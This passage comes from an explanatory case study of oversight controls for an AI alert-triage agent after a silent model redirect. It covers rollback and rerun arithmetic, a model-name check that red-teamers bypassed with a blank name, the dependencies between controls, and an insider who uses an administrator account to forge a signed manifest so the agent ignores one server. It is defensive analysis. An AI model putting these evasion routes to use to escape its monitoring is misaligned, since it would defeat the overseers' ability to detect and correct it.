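During the week, the agent dismissed 7 × 2,688 = 18,816 alerts, including 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 real attacks. The firm reruns all of them on the restored version, which would itself have missed 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 of the week's attacks. If the restored version catches everything that the newer model caught, those 4.2 are all among the 10.5, and the rerun recovers

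10.5 − 4.2 = 6.3 attacks

That assumption may well be false. When Anthropic investigated its 2026 faults, it ran an automated code reviewer on the faulty changes, using two of its models. Opus 4.7 found a bug that the older Opus 4.6 missed.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that the fall in accuracy after an update equals the share of cases the update newly gets wrong minus the share it newly gets right. In their tests, up to 3–6% of malware that a detector had caught got past it after an update, which can happen even when average accuracy improves. The firm's detection rate fell by six points, so if the newer model caught an additional 2% of all attacks, it must have missed 8% that the old version caught.

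| Attacks only the newer model catches | Attacks only the old version catches | Recovered by the rerun | Still missed from that week | Missed each week after rollback that the newer model would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 6.3 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 8% | 8.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 10% | 10.5 | 0 | 4.2 |

If the assumption is false, the rerun recovers more attacks, but the rollback reopens a gap that the newer model had closed. The firm can check for this by also running the restored version on the roughly 85 attacks that analysts confirmed that week. In the case shown in the middle row of the table, the restored version would dismiss about two of them, and engineers could write a detection rule for each.

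The restored version should use the logged results and also make fresh queries. Fresh queries would be unfair in a release test, but here the firm only wants to find the intruders.

The rerun also brings up harmless alerts. If the restored version escalates 75 harmless alerts a day that the newer model dismissed, reviewers get about 531 alerts, of which roughly six are real. That is one in 84, compared with one in 22 on a normal day. Reviewing them all takes 44 analyst-hours. Reviewers should start with the most sensitive machines, since some of the intruders have had access for a week. If reviewers wrongly close 10% of the real attacks, as usual, they will confirm 5.7 of the 6.3.

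Neither step finds the about 9.5 attacks that the agent correctly escalated that week but reviewers closed by mistake. With the 4.2 that the restored version also misses and the 0.6 that reviewers wrongly close after the rerun, about 14 of the week's 105 attacks remain undiscovered.

### Testing the repair

Engineers add software that compares the returned model name with the manifest for every answer. If they differ, the alert goes to a person. If the firm had made this comparison from the start, it would have discovered the redirect on the first alert. Anthropic offers Opus 5 users a similar setting, which pauses a flagged request instead of moving it to another model.

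A red team then spends two days testing a copy of the repaired system. It imitates a redirect by changing the name in the provider's replies, and the check catches the mismatch. When the team removes the name, the check treats the blank as a match and lets the verdict through. Engineers fix this, and the team tests again with blank, misspelled and outdated names.

The team also repeats the recovered attacks with variations, and adds older ones that the firm hasn't seen for years. *MADAR* (2025) describes how a malware detector updated only with new samples can stop detecting old ones, which attackers can then reuse. The restored snapshot has had no such update, but the team can use these tests on the model that replaces it.

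The restored version misses four of the 100 extra seeds. On Friday 4 December, the SOC manager gives the agent back its permission to dismiss sensitive alerts.

### Removing one control at a time

Without monitoring, the firm wouldn't know anything had happened. Analysts who reopened 100 random dismissals a day would need 54 days for a 95% chance of finding one missed attack, even if they recognised every one on sight. Finding one wouldn't reveal a decline either, since the agent missed some attacks even when it caught 96% of them. If the fault lasted 241 days, the time IBM gives for identifying and containing a breach, the agent would miss about 217 more attacks than at its old rate. The log would contain the changed model name throughout, but nobody would have a reason to look for it.

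Without the audit log, the firm would still get the alarm and could try a rollback, but it couldn't date the redirect or identify the affected alerts. The previous week's good seed result suggests that the fault is recent, so the firm might rerun the alerts dismissed over two weeks, about 37,600, if another system had kept them. It could never establish whether the agent had lacked the evidence of an attack or had found it and misjudged it.

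If the firm had the log but no version tracking, it would know which alerts the agent dismissed but not which model the agent was using. The decline might come from the model, a prompt, a broken data source or a change in attackers' methods, and engineers could spend weeks rewriting prompts that weren't the cause. Anthropic was in a similar position in August 2025, when complaints rose sharply and it had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. The firm would also lack a complete description of the old version if it wanted to restore it.

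Without human verification, the firm would have 531 escalations and no way to tell which six were real. It could ignore them all, or let a containment agent disconnect hundreds of legitimate machines. It would also have nobody to judge whether to restore the agent's authority.

Losing red-teaming would matter least in this case. Without it, the firm would still find the fault, roll back and recover the same attacks, but it would then restore the agent's authority with a check that a blank name could bypass. The firm would discover that flaw at the next redirect, and only if the seeds caught it.

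Each control also depends on at least one of the others for its ordinary work.

| Control | Depends on | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Human verification | Audit log | Reviewers need the raw search results to check a verdict |
| Audit log | Version tracking | A record can't explain a change in verdicts if it doesn't identify the version |
| Version tracking | Monitoring | A manifest lists changes but not whether they did any harm |
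| Monitoring | Human verification | Attacks that people have confirmed are the best models for new seeds |
| Red-teaming | Version tracking | A result applies only to the version that the team attacked |

The first four controls form a loop, so a mistake in one can spread to the others. Suppose reviewers regularly close one kind of attack as harmless. Staff then never make a seed from it, monitoring never tests for it, and a new version that misses every such attack passes all its checks. A red team from outside the firm has the best chance of catching the mistake, because it doesn't choose its attacks from the firm's case records.

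### Shared points of failure

One administrator account can defeat most of these controls if it controls the agent, the log, the seeding software and the approval queue. Suppose an intruder steals the account's password and wants the agent to ignore one server. The intruder saves a false correction stating that alerts from that server are routine maintenance, signs a new manifest that includes the correction, and approves the change. The intruder can also check the list of upcoming seeds to see which alerts to leave alone.

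By Monday the agent has caught 96 of 100 seeds. The manifest has a valid signature, the approval is on file and the log's hash chain passes its check. An outside copy of the log's root would expose changes to old records, but the intruder hasn't changed any.

The best protection is to have a second person approve every new manifest from a separate account, and for the agent not to start without that approval. The firm should next move the log somewhere the first account can't access, and then give the seed list to someone who doesn't run the agent. A company with three security staff can't separate every role, but two of them can approve each other's changes and an outside supplier can hold the log.

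The provider is another shared weakness. The returned model name is only the provider's claim, and if the provider's software kept returning the old name after the model changed, the log and the manifest would both be wrong. The seeds would still reveal the decline, because they measure what the agent does, but the firm would have to find out some other way when the decline began.

A provider can also stop several controls at once by cutting off access. OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to models covered by its cybersecurity safeguards if their traffic looks suspicious. A rerun of a week's attacks or a red-team exercise could plausibly look suspicious. If the firm lost access on 30 November, the agent and the rerun would both stop. OpenAI advises customers to "fail closed when review is unavailable", which for a triage agent means that unexamined alerts wait for a person.

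Missing evidence has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a laptop stops sending its activity log, the agent, the reviewers and the rerun all rely on the same incomplete data, so their agreement is very little evidence that the conclusion is right.

### The record of who decided what

The firm's final record has to include both the decisions made before the fault and the response to it. The record shows what each party controlled and what they knew when they acted, but who pays for any damage depends mainly on the contract. The firm had been saving the returned model name for weeks, and the first row records who approved a version with no alarm on it.

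| Time | Who | Decision or action | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | SOC manager | Approved version triage-1103b with no alarm for a changed model name | Signed approval and manifest |
| 23 November, 09:00 | Provider | Redirected the snapshot's name without notice | Model names returned before and after |
| 23–30 November | Triage agent, under rule 4 | Dismissed 18,816 alerts | One record for each, with raw search results |
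| 30 November, 08:00 | Monitoring software, at a threshold set by the detection lead | Raised the alarm | The ten missed seeds |
| 30 November, 09:00 | Detection lead | Rolled back to the September snapshot | Both manifests and the reason |
| 30 November, 09:10 | SOC manager | Withdrew permission to dismiss sensitive alerts | Permission change |
| 2 December | Named analysts | Confirmed six attacks and closed 525 alerts | What each analyst saw and decided |
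| 3 December | Red-team lead | Failed the repair over blank model names, then passed the corrected version | Test cases, number of attempts and version tested |
| 4 December | SOC manager | Restored the permission, accepting that about 14 of the week's attacks might remain undiscovered | Seed results, retest and signed approval |
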